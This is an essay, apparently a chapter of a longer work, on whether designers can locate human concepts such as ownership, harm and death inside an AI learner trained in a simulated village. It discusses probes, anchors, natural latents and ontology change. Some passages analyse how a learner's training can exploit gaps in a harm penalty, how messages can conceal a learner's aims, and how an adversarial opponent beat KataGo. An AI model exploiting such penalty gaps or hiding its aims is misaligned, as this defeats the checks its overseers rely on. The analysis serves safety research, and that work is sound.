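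One objection is that "Ana" refers to Ana because Ana causes people to use that name. Putnam replied that this only adds the sentence "Ana causes people to use 'Ana'" to the list, and "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other word. His critics, including David Lewis, answered that Ana has to cause the use, but nobody has to describe that causation correctly. If they are right, a connection to the world can fix reference even if no theory of the connection could.

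The critics' answer seems right for the village. The designers can move Ana's axe and watch which of the learner's numbers change, and this doesn't depend on what the word "cause" refers to. But a method that uses only similarity tables discards this evidence, so Putnam's argument still applies to it.

The mathematician Max Newman had made a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that beyond our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the world. Newman pointed out that this would be almost no knowledge. Given enough things, there is always some relation among them with any structure you like, because a relation can be any set of pairs. Knowing that such a relation exists tells us only how many things there are.

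Similarly, the designers would learn nothing from finding that *some* relation among the learner's patterns has the same structure as human similarity. So they fix the formula for similarity before comparing the tables, and if the tables agree, that is a real discovery.

The designers can easily lose this protection by trying many formulas. Four concepts have six similarities, which can come in 720 orders if no two are equal. If the designers try 24 assignments on each of 30 tables, made with different formulas and different layers of the network, they make 720 comparisons and should expect about one perfect agreement in order even if the learner's similarities are random. Ten concepts have 45 similarities and about 10⁵⁶ possible orders, so a perfect match by luck is very unlikely. The choice of formula and layer still matters in larger studies. Herbst and colleagues note that earlier tests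 of convergence commonly report only the best score over all pairs of layers.

### A few anchors

An anchor is a human concept paired with the pattern that the designers already know corresponds to it. To get an anchor for injury, they could have Ben strike Ana in front of the learner and see whether *Q* or *R* becomes active. In the case of the opposites, an anchor for harm would also settle which patterns correspond to help, friend and enemy.

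Anchors also make the search easier. Ten concepts allow 10! = 3,628,800 assignments, but three anchors leave 7! = 5,040. The designers could anchor concepts that have clear signs, such as food, striking and carrying, and use similarities to look for concepts like ownership.

Anchors partly answer Putnam's and Newman's objections, because an anchor depends on what happens in the village as well as on how the learner's patterns relate to one another. Unanchored concepts can still be swapped with one another if they play symmetrical roles. An anchor can also link a pattern to the wrong concept, because a scene in which Ben strikes Ana is an example of several things at once.

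Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that a mapping between models fitted on some concepts can work for others. For each word, they calculated the change in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 shared words as anchors to fit a rotation from a text-only model to a model that also takes images. "Elephant" and "dog" were not among the anchors. When they rotated the difference between the changes for those two words into the second model and added it while the model was processing a photograph of a dog, the model answered that it saw an elephant.

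The same approach worked with image classifiers that had never seen text. It used nearly 600 class names as anchors and 120 other classes as a test. This is better evidence than similar tables, because the transferred concept changed what the model did. But people had labelled the classifiers' training images with those same classes, so human categories had shaped both sides.

The village designers may also be unable to find hundreds of anchors. In a space with *d* dimensions, *k* anchors in independent directions fix a rotation only along those directions and leave it free in the other *d* − *k*. Herbst and colleagues found that a space of about 100 dimensions captured most of what vision and language models share. If the village learner is similar, the designers would need about 100 anchors, and more if their measurements were noisy.

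### An agent that could swap left and right

Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, encountered the symmetry problem in agents that learned to play Atari games. The agents follow written rules, such as going right if the player is left of a ladder. The rules contain the words "left of", but a small network has to learn their meaning from experience. The network takes the position of one object relative to another and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Shindo and colleagues point out that nothing in the learning process itself prevents the network from swapping "left" and "right".

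A complete swap would send the player away from the ladder, so reward should discourage it. But in the first stage of training, the agents got reward only for major achievements such as reaching the top of the screen, and that reward provides little information about the meaning of any one word.

The researchers therefore had a language model write a short program defining the ordinary meaning of each spatial concept, and penalised the network during training for departing from these definitions. In a simplified version of the game Kangaroo, agents without this guidance scored 1,280 points on average. Agents with it scored up to 3,625, close to the 3,683 points of an agent whose designers had written the concepts by hand. Agents that used the language model's definitions unchanged scored at most 1,112, because in this game "left of a ladder" also has to mean being on the same platform. The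 guided agents could adjust the definitions during training, while the penalty discouraged large changes. In another game, Seaquest, the guidance made little difference (981 points compared with 953).

Some mistakes remained, usually when the penalty was weak. Some agents treated the player as left of a ladder on a different platform. In others, the concept of being on a ladder was skewed towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top brought so much reward. The village learner's concept of ownership could likewise drift towards whatever matters most for its own meals.

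The village designers could write a rough program for "holding" just as easily. A program for ownership would have to keep track of gifts and loans, and the learner's network would need a part to which that program could be attached. In *GRAIL*, the designers built such a part into the agent for every concept.

### Translating the villagers' private messages

If the villagers can exchange signals during training, they may develop their own code. Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein worked on translating such codes in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). Their agents played cooperative games, such as picking out a colour or steering two cars safely, and sent each other lists of numbers that people couldn't read.

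Andreas and colleagues held that a message and a sentence mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. They wrote this belief as a probability for each possible situation, given the message or sentence and what the listener can see, and translated each message into the sentence whose probabilities came closest. If messages were instead translated into whatever people tend to say in the same situations, a remark that people make in nearly every situation would look like a good translation of nearly every message.

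For example, suppose the learner sends a certain message about an axe. These invented figures show what a listener should believe after the message, and after each of two English sentences:

| Situation | Learner's message | "Somebody is next to it" | "It belongs to somebody" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, somebody next to it | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Owned, nobody near | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Unowned, somebody next to it | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
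| Unowned, nobody near | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A standard measure of the distance from one set of probabilities *p* to another set *q* is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). The distance is 0.12 for "Somebody is next to it" and 0.58 for "It belongs to somebody", so the message is mainly about who is nearby, even if the learner often sends it about owned axes.

Andreas and colleagues reported that people and agents who communicated through such a translator earned only slightly less reward than players who shared a language. But the method requires records of people talking while they play the same game, and the translator can always find a closest sentence, even if it is a bad fit. Messages also contain only what is useful for the agents to tell each other, so a learner that tracks owners in order to rob them has no reason to reveal that it does.

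### Teaching words to an agent that acts

*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), by Karl Moritz Hermann, Felix Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, was an early demonstration of an agent learning words. The agent saw a simulated room, read a short instruction naming an object, and got a reward for finding the right one. It learned very little from reward alone, so the researchers also trained it to predict parts of its own experience. It then learned words for shapes, colours and relations, and could follow instructions that combined familiar words in new ways. It also learned new words faster as its vocabulary grew.

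This agent had words from the start. The village learner would be more like DECSTR, an agent that Ahmed Akakzia, Cédric Colas and colleagues described in 2020. DECSTR first explored by itself, setting its own goals for arranging blocks, and only later learned to connect sentences with arrangements that satisfied them. But its designers had built in the relations "close" and "above", so it already had suitable concepts to connect the sentences to.

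Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* that language can do more than label concepts. If an agent often hears "red" with different red objects, its internal states for those objects become more alike. If it must also act on the word, by picking up red things when told to, its policy becomes sensitive to colour. An agent that has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green ones on a table may then be able to grasp a green one without further training.

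Language can also direct exploration. An agent that looks for new sights can watch leaves move in the wind forever, because no two moments are quite the same. If it looks instead for situations that need new descriptions, it soon loses interest in the leaves. In the village, such an agent might look for its first loan or its first broken promise.

### Whether a new word changes the concept

There is a good argument for teaching the village learner a language. Its designers struggled to think of enough contrast cases for ownership, and ordinary speech is full of them. People say that Ben has borrowed the axe, that Ana wants it back, or that nobody saw him take it but it was still stealing. A person can also tell the learner why it got something wrong. Colas and colleagues hold that an agent could never learn people's norms and values in social isolation, and ownership depends heavily on norms.

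But a new word may attach to the nearest concept the learner already has. Suppose the learner hears descriptions of 1,000 occasions on which someone takes a tool. Half of them are thefts. A chase follows 450 of the thefts and 50 of the other cases. If the learner takes "steal" to mean "take something and get chased", it will be right 900 times. Further training might correct the 100 errors, or the learner might memorise them as exceptions.

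More words won't necessarily help, because they can all attach to the wrong concepts in a consistent way. If "steal" means taking something and getting chased, "borrow" might mean taking something and not getting chased, and "owner" might mean whoever does the chasing. Many ordinary sentences about property would still be roughly true with these meanings. This is a milder form of Putnam's problem, and talking to the learner about property might not expose it for a long time.

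Philosophers disagree about what language does even for people. Colas and colleagues describe Daniel Dennett's view that exposure to language reorganises the brain, much like installing new software, and Andy Clark's view that language is a tool that lets the brain solve new problems without changing how it computes. If Dennett is right about the village learner, learning the word "steal" could give it a better concept of theft. If Clark is right, the learner might discuss theft sensibly while its old concept still guided its actions.

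How the designers teach the words probably matters more than which philosopher is right. If they freeze the learner's network and train only a translator, words can only refer to concepts the network already has. If they train the whole network, its concepts can change, but they will change most where the learner needs a distinction in order to act. Instructions are therefore better than descriptions. If the learner gets food for obeying "Bring Ana's axe" when Ben is holding it and his own axe is lying next to Ana, it can't succeed by going to the nearest villager or by predicting chases. Daily life in the village gave it little reason to learn the distinction, but these tasks would.

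The experiments that Colas and colleagues describe make this plausible, but they mostly concern colours, blocks and simple relations, and many of the agents had language from the beginning. They are therefore weak evidence that a mature agent would rebuild its idea of property because someone taught it a word. The village designers could test this by comparing the run in which Ana gives Ben an axe with the run in which she lends it to him. If a probe can tell the runs apart after the lessons but could not before, the lessons have changed what the learner represents. A further test is whether the learner then leaves the borrowed axe alone when nobody has given it an instruction.

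## When the agent's concepts divide the world differently

Probes, anchors and language lessons work best if the village learner already has the concept its designers want, or one very close to it. But it may have neither. A mismatch occurs when none of the agent's concepts has the same extension as the human concept, which can happen in several ways.

### Kinds of mismatch

A concept is too coarse if it lumps together situations that people separate. The learner might have a single concept for a tool changing hands, which covers gifts, loans and thefts.

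The learner's concepts can also be finer than ours. It might sort other villagers' axes by whether the owner hits back, fetches friends or only sulks, without grouping them all together as owned. This is the mildest kind of mismatch, because the designers can combine the three groups themselves. But if their examples include no owners who sulk, they will combine only two of the groups, and the learner can keep taking axes from owners in the third.

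A concept cuts across ours if it includes some things that ours excludes and misses some that ours includes. "Axe that gets me chased" includes an ownerless axe that Ben guards out of spite, and misses Ana's axe if she is too slow to chase anyone. Similarly, the monkeys that relied on red to recognise people mistook some other things for people and failed to recognise some people.

Sometimes the learner lacks information that the human concept depends on. If its memory goes back only a minute, it has no access to the history that determines who owns what, so it can't find the boundary of ownership, however finely it classifies what it currently observes.

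Finally, a concept can match ours everywhere in the simulation but differ from ours outside it. The most dangerous example is probably the one involving the villagers who return 30 seconds after someone strikes them down.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, similarly distinguishes problems of granularity, where the level of detail changes, from problems of context, which can be environmental or social. The returning dead are part of the village's environment. Moving to a village where tools belong to whoever is using them would change the social context. The thesis argues that these problems differ in difficulty and need different methods, and the village cases support this.

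### The cost of a coarse concept

Suppose the learner bars the doors of huts to keep animals out, and doesn't keep track of who is inside. In 20 situations that it cannot tell apart, barring the door traps somebody 12 times and is harmless 8 times. The internal state *z* is the same in all 20, so any pointer *g*(*z*) must give the same answer each time. "Harmful" would be wrong 8 times and "harmless" 12 times, so no probe can make fewer than 8 errors, however many labels it is trained on.

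In general, if the agent divides situations into groups that it can't see inside, and group *k* contains *a*ₖ harmful situations and *b*ₖ harmless ones, the smallest possible number of errors is

Σ min(*a*ₖ, *b*ₖ).

The designers can still choose which errors they get. If they consider a missed harm ten times as bad as a needless prohibition, the label "harmful" gives a weighted error of 8 and the label "harmless" gives 120. They should therefore penalise every barred door and accept that animals will get into some empty huts. That is reasonable for doors, but they could hardly penalise all walking if the learner were unable to tell harmful from harmless ways of walking.

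A graded answer doesn't help much. A well-fitted probe would output 0.6 in all 20 situations, so the penalty would be 0.6λ for each door. The learner would then bar every door or none, depending on whether its benefit from barring a door exceeds 0.6λ.

### Villagers who come back after 30 seconds

In the village, everyone who falls comes back, so "killed" and "briefly out of play" apply to the same events. No recording from the village can therefore show which of the two concepts the learner has, or which one a penalty is attached to. The difference matters a great deal outside the village, where those who are killed don't come back.

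Three penalties show how this could go wrong. Suppose the learner takes one step per second and discounts later rewards by Dreamer's factor, γ = 0.997. The table gives the total penalty for striking a villager down, as the learner would assess it at the moment of the blow.

| Penalty | Villager returns after 30 seconds | Villager never returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for every second the villager is down | 28.7 | 333 |
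| 28.7 points for each fall | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| 31.4 points each time a fallen villager returns | 28.7 | 0 |

All three penalties would train the same behaviour in the village. If the learner then moved to a world where death is permanent, one would penalise killing nearly 12 times as heavily as before, another would penalise it the same amount, and the last would not penalise it at all. Nobody would write the last penalty on purpose, but a network that learned to recognise "struck down" from recordings that all end with the villager walking back into view could easily end up depending on that reappearance.

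The learner's idea of harm could also be right in the village and terrible outside it. Suppose villagers who are struck down return at full health. If Ana has a fever, the fastest cure is to strike her down, and by either of the formal definitions this does her no harm, since she ends up better off than if the learner had left her alone. A learner with a perfect grasp of harm would therefore strike down sick villagers. Two learners that behave identically in the village could still act differently in a world where death is permanent. One that works out what will happen to Ana each time would stop once it learned that the dead stay dead, but one that has memorised that hitting the sick is fine would continue even after learning this.

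The designers control the simulator, so they can create the missing contrast by making some deaths permanent. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. But if 2% of fallen villagers disappear for good, and nothing shows in advance which ones, the expected loss from a blow under the per-second penalty rises only from 28.7 to 34.8 points, so the learner gains little by becoming more careful. Making permanence predictable would be better, for instance by having villagers who fall in the swamp never return. The learner would then benefit from representing the difference, and the designers could see whether it fights less in the swamp.

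### Why different learners might reach the same concepts

The designers would have less to worry about if most learners ended up with roughly our concepts. Under what the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because the world favours certain concepts. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A container of gas has an astronomical number of moving molecules, but one part of the gas reveals almost nothing about a distant part except the temperature. Any learner that had to predict the gas with limited capacity would do well to represent temperature.

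Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely candidates for its meaning before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the human concepts that researchers have found in neural networks and the similarities between networks, although most of those networks learned from human data. The theorem they prove doesn't depend on human data and is the more interesting part of their case.

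A latent variable, or latent, is something in a model that nobody observes directly and that the model uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose the designers and the learner each have a model of Ana, who on any given day has either a fever all day or no fever. Let *X*₁ be everything she does in the morning and *X*₂ everything she does in the evening. The designers' latent Λ is whether she has a fever. The learner's latent Λ′ could be anything. The theorem has three conditions:

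1. Both models give the same probabilities for *X*₁ and *X*₂.
2. Each latent accounts for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Once the designers know whether Ana has a fever, her morning tells them nothing more about her evening, and the same goes for the learner and Λ′. This condition is called mediation.
3. The morning alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is the evening alone. This is called redundancy.

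A latent that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. By the theorem, Λ is then a function of Λ′. So whatever variable the learner uses to connect Ana's mornings with her evenings, its value is enough to tell whether she has a fever.

The proof relies on Λ′ accounting for the whole connection between the morning and the evening, which means Λ′ contains all the information they share. The fever can be recovered from either one, so Λ′ must contain it. Conversely, the learner could use a complete record of the morning or of the evening as its latent, since either trivially accounts for the connection. A concept that the designers can recover from every latent the learner might use must therefore be recoverable from the morning alone and from the evening alone, which makes it redundant. Natural latents are thus the only concepts guaranteed to be recoverable from whatever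 latent the learner uses, unless one assumes more about the learner. If the learner's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. The uncertainty that remains about Λ once Λ′ is known, measured in bits, is at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂,

where ε₁ measures how far Λ′ falls short of mediation and ε₂ how far Λ falls short of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always reveals which side won in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so it must determine the winner of the first batch to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

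For a yes-or-no concept, 0.12 bits of uncertainty is equivalent to an error rate of about 1.6% if the errors are spread evenly. In Carol's case they aren't, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, where the bias hardly helps. Similarly, the average uncertainty can be low even if the learner's concept is useless for predicting ours in a few situations, and those may be the disputed cases that the designers care about.

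### What the theorem means for the village

Fever fits the theorem well, but ownership fits it only in some villages. Gifts and loans look alike, so an observer can't tell who owns an object from a handover alone, and the redundancy condition fails. The designers can bring ownership much closer to a natural latent by having makers carve marks on their tools, borrowers ask permission and the whole village chase thieves, so that many separate scenes each reveal the owner. This argument for such customs is stronger than the one from prediction alone, because it concerns what every accurate model must contain.

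The theorem gives no guarantee about the concept of death, because it applies to the distribution of events the two models share, and "gone for good" never varies within that distribution. Nobody in the village ever dies for good, so the value is always "no", and the learner's latents determine it perfectly but trivially.

The theorem also requires the learner's predictions to agree with the designers', which an imperfect world model can't ensure. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, and the designers still have to find it among thousands of numbers. The learner's latent can contain far more than the designers' concept, so it may well be finer. But when the theorem's conditions hold, the latent can't be too coarse to recover the concept from.

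*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that concepts converge only partly. Groups of people on different continents form concepts for the same stable regularities in the world, but even good concepts split, merge and get renamed as people find better explanations. If this happens even among humans, the designers should expect some differences between their own concepts and the learner's.

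### Concepts that depend on who holds them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects human and AI concepts to agree more on some subjects than on others. He wouldn't be surprised to find something like our concept of an electron inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts for what one can do with things, and the least on concepts whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of whoever holds them. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand", which depends on the mind that has to do the understanding, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort.

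The village has many such concepts. If the learner never gets tired, it may not distinguish between handing Ana one basket to carry and handing her forty. This matters because people's values are often about variables in their own picture of the world, such as tiredness or dignity, rather than quantities a physicist would measure.

Still, the learner has the same reason to represent Ana's tiredness as her hunger, since both change what she does, and it doesn't need to get tired itself to do so. The concept would be about her rather than shared with her, and the learner might use it only to choose when to steal her berries, but the designers could still point to it. Yudkowsky's doubt is stronger where a human category leaves few traces in behaviour. If Ana hides that she feels insulted, for example, the learner has much less to learn from than if she limps.

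Steve Byrnes raises a different problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He wanted a precise concept of manipulation that developers could build into an AI's motives, so that the AI could teach people without manipulating what they want. He now thinks there probably isn't one, at least not one useful for this purpose, because the ordinary concept rests on a false picture of agency.

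In that picture, a person's will starts chains of events but has no causes. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and the victim presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and call the victim manipulated. Empowerment is then the ability of this uncaused will to bring about what the person wants. But what people want has causes, from hormones to conversations, and a better model of a person includes more of those causes. Byrnes concludes that the better an agent can model someone, the less sense it makes for it to ask whether that person is acting freely.

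Other researchers have considered several repairs. One is to define agency relative to an observer, like temperature, which is rigorous even though it depends on an observer who can't track every molecule. Perhaps agency is what we see when we can predict where someone will end up but not how they will get there. Byrnes replies that if an AI brainwashed him into wanting paperclips and he then pursued them cleverly, he would still be an agent by this definition. Another idea is to compare what a person ends up wanting with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But true facts change what people want too, so an AI that avoided every such change couldn't tell anyone much.

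Byrnes also doubts that an agent could learn the concept from its own case and apply it to people, as Jacob Cannell's proposal about empowerment seems to require. An agent that wants paperclips will resist having its goals changed because a change would lead to fewer paperclips. People object to manipulation partly because they are still working out what they want, and the paperclip agent has no such process to protect.

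The village designers meet a small version of this problem. Ana's axe changes owner only if she gives it away freely, but a learner that models her well enough finds causes for every handover. Ordinary property rules treat a gift as invalid if it was obtained by a threat or a lie, and the designers can label such cases without settling what free will is. These rules don't cover a learner that spends a month arranging Ana's days, without threats or lies, until she wants to be rid of her axe. The village learner is unlikely to manage that, so Byrnes's argument is a more serious problem for very capable agents, and for concepts like consent, than for a learner that hits people and takes their tools.

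### What chess and Go programs learned

Game-playing programs give some evidence of how large the mismatches get in practice. Researchers had used probes to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for directions in its internal state that separated the two.

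They kept only the directions that passed two tests. A concept counted as novel if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than the patterns in human games did. It counted as teachable if an earlier version of AlphaZero made better choices in new positions after training on examples of the concept. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, and all four did better on new positions after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

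AlphaZero seems to have had concepts that human play didn't contain, and exceptional human players could learn something about them from examples alone. The village designers might likewise be able to study how the learner sorts axes until they could predict where its sorting differs from their own. But the teachability test had already removed any concept that the earlier version couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show how many unteachable concepts there are. The grandmasters may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves without learning the concept behind them, and four players are too few to measure the effect well.

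The Go programs are less reassuring. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the other player's stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. Much of the skill is in judging which groups are safe. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. But Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo could search far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. The opponent is otherwise weak enough that amateurs can beat it.

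The opponent's most effective strategy is to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround it. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, although a person watching would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned this strategy and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo must have something like the concept of a safe group, because nobody could play good Go without one. Its concept presumably agrees with the human one in nearly all ordinary positions, and goes wrong on rings of stones because they are rare. Neither millions of games nor KataGo's excellent results had exposed this error.

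Repairs have only partly worked. A 2024 study by Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training on attack positions that people had set up, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against the repaired program. Most of the reliable new attacks were further variations on encirclement. The repaired programs had apparently learned about particular rings without learning what makes a ring unsafe.

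A learner that maximises *r* − λ*g*(*z*) gains whenever it finds a profitable harmful act that *g* misses. So even though nobody in the village is training an attacker, the learner's own training searches for gaps in its concept of harm, much as the Go opponent searched for gaps in KataGo's concept of safety.

### When the agent revises its ontology

A pointer that works today can also fail because the agent learns something. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to the states of its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent might then adopt a quantum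 theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. Let *U* give the value of each state in the old model, and let φ turn each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over the old states. The agent can then value a new state by translating it with φ and averaging *U* over the resulting probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

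De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. In the best of 10 runs, the method matched the old ends with the new ends almost exactly and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is sensible. It can see when it is at either end, and this prevents the translation from swapping left and right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

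Applied to the village, this method could give death the same value as being knocked down. Suppose the old model has two states for Ana, up and down, and a villager who is down has a 1 in 30 chance of returning each second. The learner then moves to a world with a third state, in which she never returns. The method would match this state to "down", because Ana is missing in both and the old model gives a probability of 29/30 that she will still be missing a second later. Giving both states the same value might be acceptable if the goal counted the seconds a villager spends down, but if it counted falls, killing Ana would be no worse than knocking her over.

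Arbital describes a diamond-making agent that cannot adopt a new ontology because it can consider only universes built from indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in an atomic universe containing a vast computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It will then try to make diamonds in the universe it imagines outside the simulation. A learner whose world model cannot represent permanent death might similarly keep predicting that each missing villager will be back any moment.

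Even an agent that reinterprets its goal sensibly has to make choices that its old goal didn't settle. Once the diamond maker knows about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since it has some but not all of the abilities of the people we are used to valuing. The answer depends on what one cares about, so it can't be derived from the structure of the two models alone. The agent could ask its programmers, but its concept of a programmer may need reinterpreting too.

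### Extending a concept past its training

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats all such changes as one problem, from a car in a new colour to a new theory of physics. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the breakdown of old concepts "model splintering" and carrying a concept into the new situation "concept extrapolation". Some old concepts have one clear successor, as the pre-relativistic concept of energy does, but others have several. "Hot" once covered both what physicists now define as temperature and the way warmth feels to people, which are now separate concepts.

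Armstrong illustrates the danger with a set of pictures in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and people who aren't smiling have "sad". An AI gets reward for the happy pictures. The data don't show whether the reward is for the smile or for the word, so an AI that learns to edit the text could write "happy" across a miserable face. His remedy is for the AI to notice when the two features no longer occur together and to produce several possible interpretations of the reward.

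There are always too many features that a label could refer to. Suppose an image of one zero above another is labelled "zero", and an image of one 1 above another is labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve in the image would fit the label equally well. Armstrong proposes looking at more images, without labels. If many of them show a zero above a 1, the useful question is whether the upper or the lower digit determines the label. If they show digits cut in half and recombined, the useful candidates are the halves. The unlabelled images show which features occur separately, and so which candidates are worth keeping.

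This would suit the village designers, who have few good labels but unlimited recordings. In the village, falling, being absent and returning always go together. A few unlabelled recordings from a place where some who fall never return would be enough to separate "falls" from "falls and returns".

Armstrong also believes that an AI with a good world model would find the right candidate fairly easily. If the AI is given videos of happy people, the best fit to the data is always "videos like these", but "actual people being happy" should rank close behind, well ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he hasn't proved this. He also acknowledges that extrapolation can fail, because human values aren't pieces of a single well-defined whole. His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the men who wrote the words had not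 intended. The example is less comforting than he suggests, since the change took well over a century and people disagreed about it throughout.

### Remedies and the mismatches they reveal

The designers have three main ways to deal with a mismatch. They can keep several candidate concepts and have the learner hold back where they conflict, train the learner further until it makes the missing distinction, or repeat their tests whenever the learner moves to a new world. Each reveals some kinds of mismatch and misses others.

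| Mismatch | Disagreement among candidates | Further training | Tests in the new world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | Usually missed | Revealed if errors fall as the network learns the distinction | Revealed if people judge the cases one by one |
| Finer than ours | Revealed if candidates join different groups | Usually missed | Revealed when an unlabelled group turns up |
| Cuts across ours | Revealed if a better candidate is on the list | Revealed if the examples include contrast cases | Revealed if the tests include contrast cases |
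| Lacks an ingredient | Usually missed | Revealed if errors refuse to fall | Revealed, but looks like coarseness |
| Agrees only in the simulation | Revealed if the candidates separate outside | Missed unless training includes the new conditions | Revealed |

If the learner holds back whenever the candidate concepts disagree, and the right concept is among them, then any verdict on which they all agree is correct. The designers can't ensure that the right concept is included by keeping every concept that fits their labels, because those concepts disagree about every new situation and the learner would never act in one. They need a short list, and if the right concept isn't on it, the candidates can all be wrong together. This also happens when *z* is too coarse. Every candidate is a function of *z*, so none of them can separate the 20 barred doors. To detect coarseness, the designers would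 do better to search their labelled data for pairs of scenes with nearly identical internal states and opposite labels.

When the candidates disagree, software can pause the learner and show the scene to a person. If the learner makes 10,000 choices a day and the candidates disagree on 1% of them, people have a manageable 100 scenes to judge each day. If the rate jumps to 20% after a move to another village, people won't be able to keep up with 2,000 scenes a day, but the jump itself is a clear warning. Pausing can also be dangerous, because Ana may drown while the learner waits on the riverbank for someone to decide whether it may grab her.

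Further training helps most when the designers already know which distinction is missing, so they need some other method to find it first. They can then use the training to find out why it was missing. If the learner soon gets the barred doors right once the training requires it, the information was available and the network wasn't using it. If it keeps making 8 errors in 20, either its observations don't contain the answer or its memory doesn't keep it, and the designers have to change the learner itself.

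Some distinctions are also harder to teach than others. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), artificial agents learned names for visual categories. They did best on categories that matched their existing visual organisation, and still did well when the researchers extended a category in a coherent way. When a name covered very different things, accuracy fell to near chance. The agents came to agree on names, but there was no sign that this changed how they organised what they saw. A category like "theft", which covers a quiet walk across a field and a violent struggle, is likely to be hard to teach for the same reason, at least to a learner that sorts scenes by how they look. Even if the learner succeeds on the new training examples, that success may not extend far beyond them, as with the repaired Go programs.

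Testing after a change of world is the only method in the table that can reveal every kind of mismatch, but the designers need test scenes from the new world. The old scenes can still show whether the learner's own concepts have shifted, but a concept that agrees with ours throughout the simulation will pass all of them. A random selection of new scenes can easily be too small. If the learner's concept disagrees with ours in 1 situation in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 situations has a 37% chance of missing the disagreement, and a test of 3,000 still has a 5% chance.

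It is more efficient to look where the learner's predictions fail. In a world with permanent death, its world model will predict that a fallen villager is about to return, and the prediction will fail at the 31st second. The designers could program the learner to stop whenever it makes an error that large, but if it discovers the error through its own actions, somebody has to die first. They should instead play it recordings from the new world, including accidents that were nobody's fault, and look for failed predictions before they let it act there.
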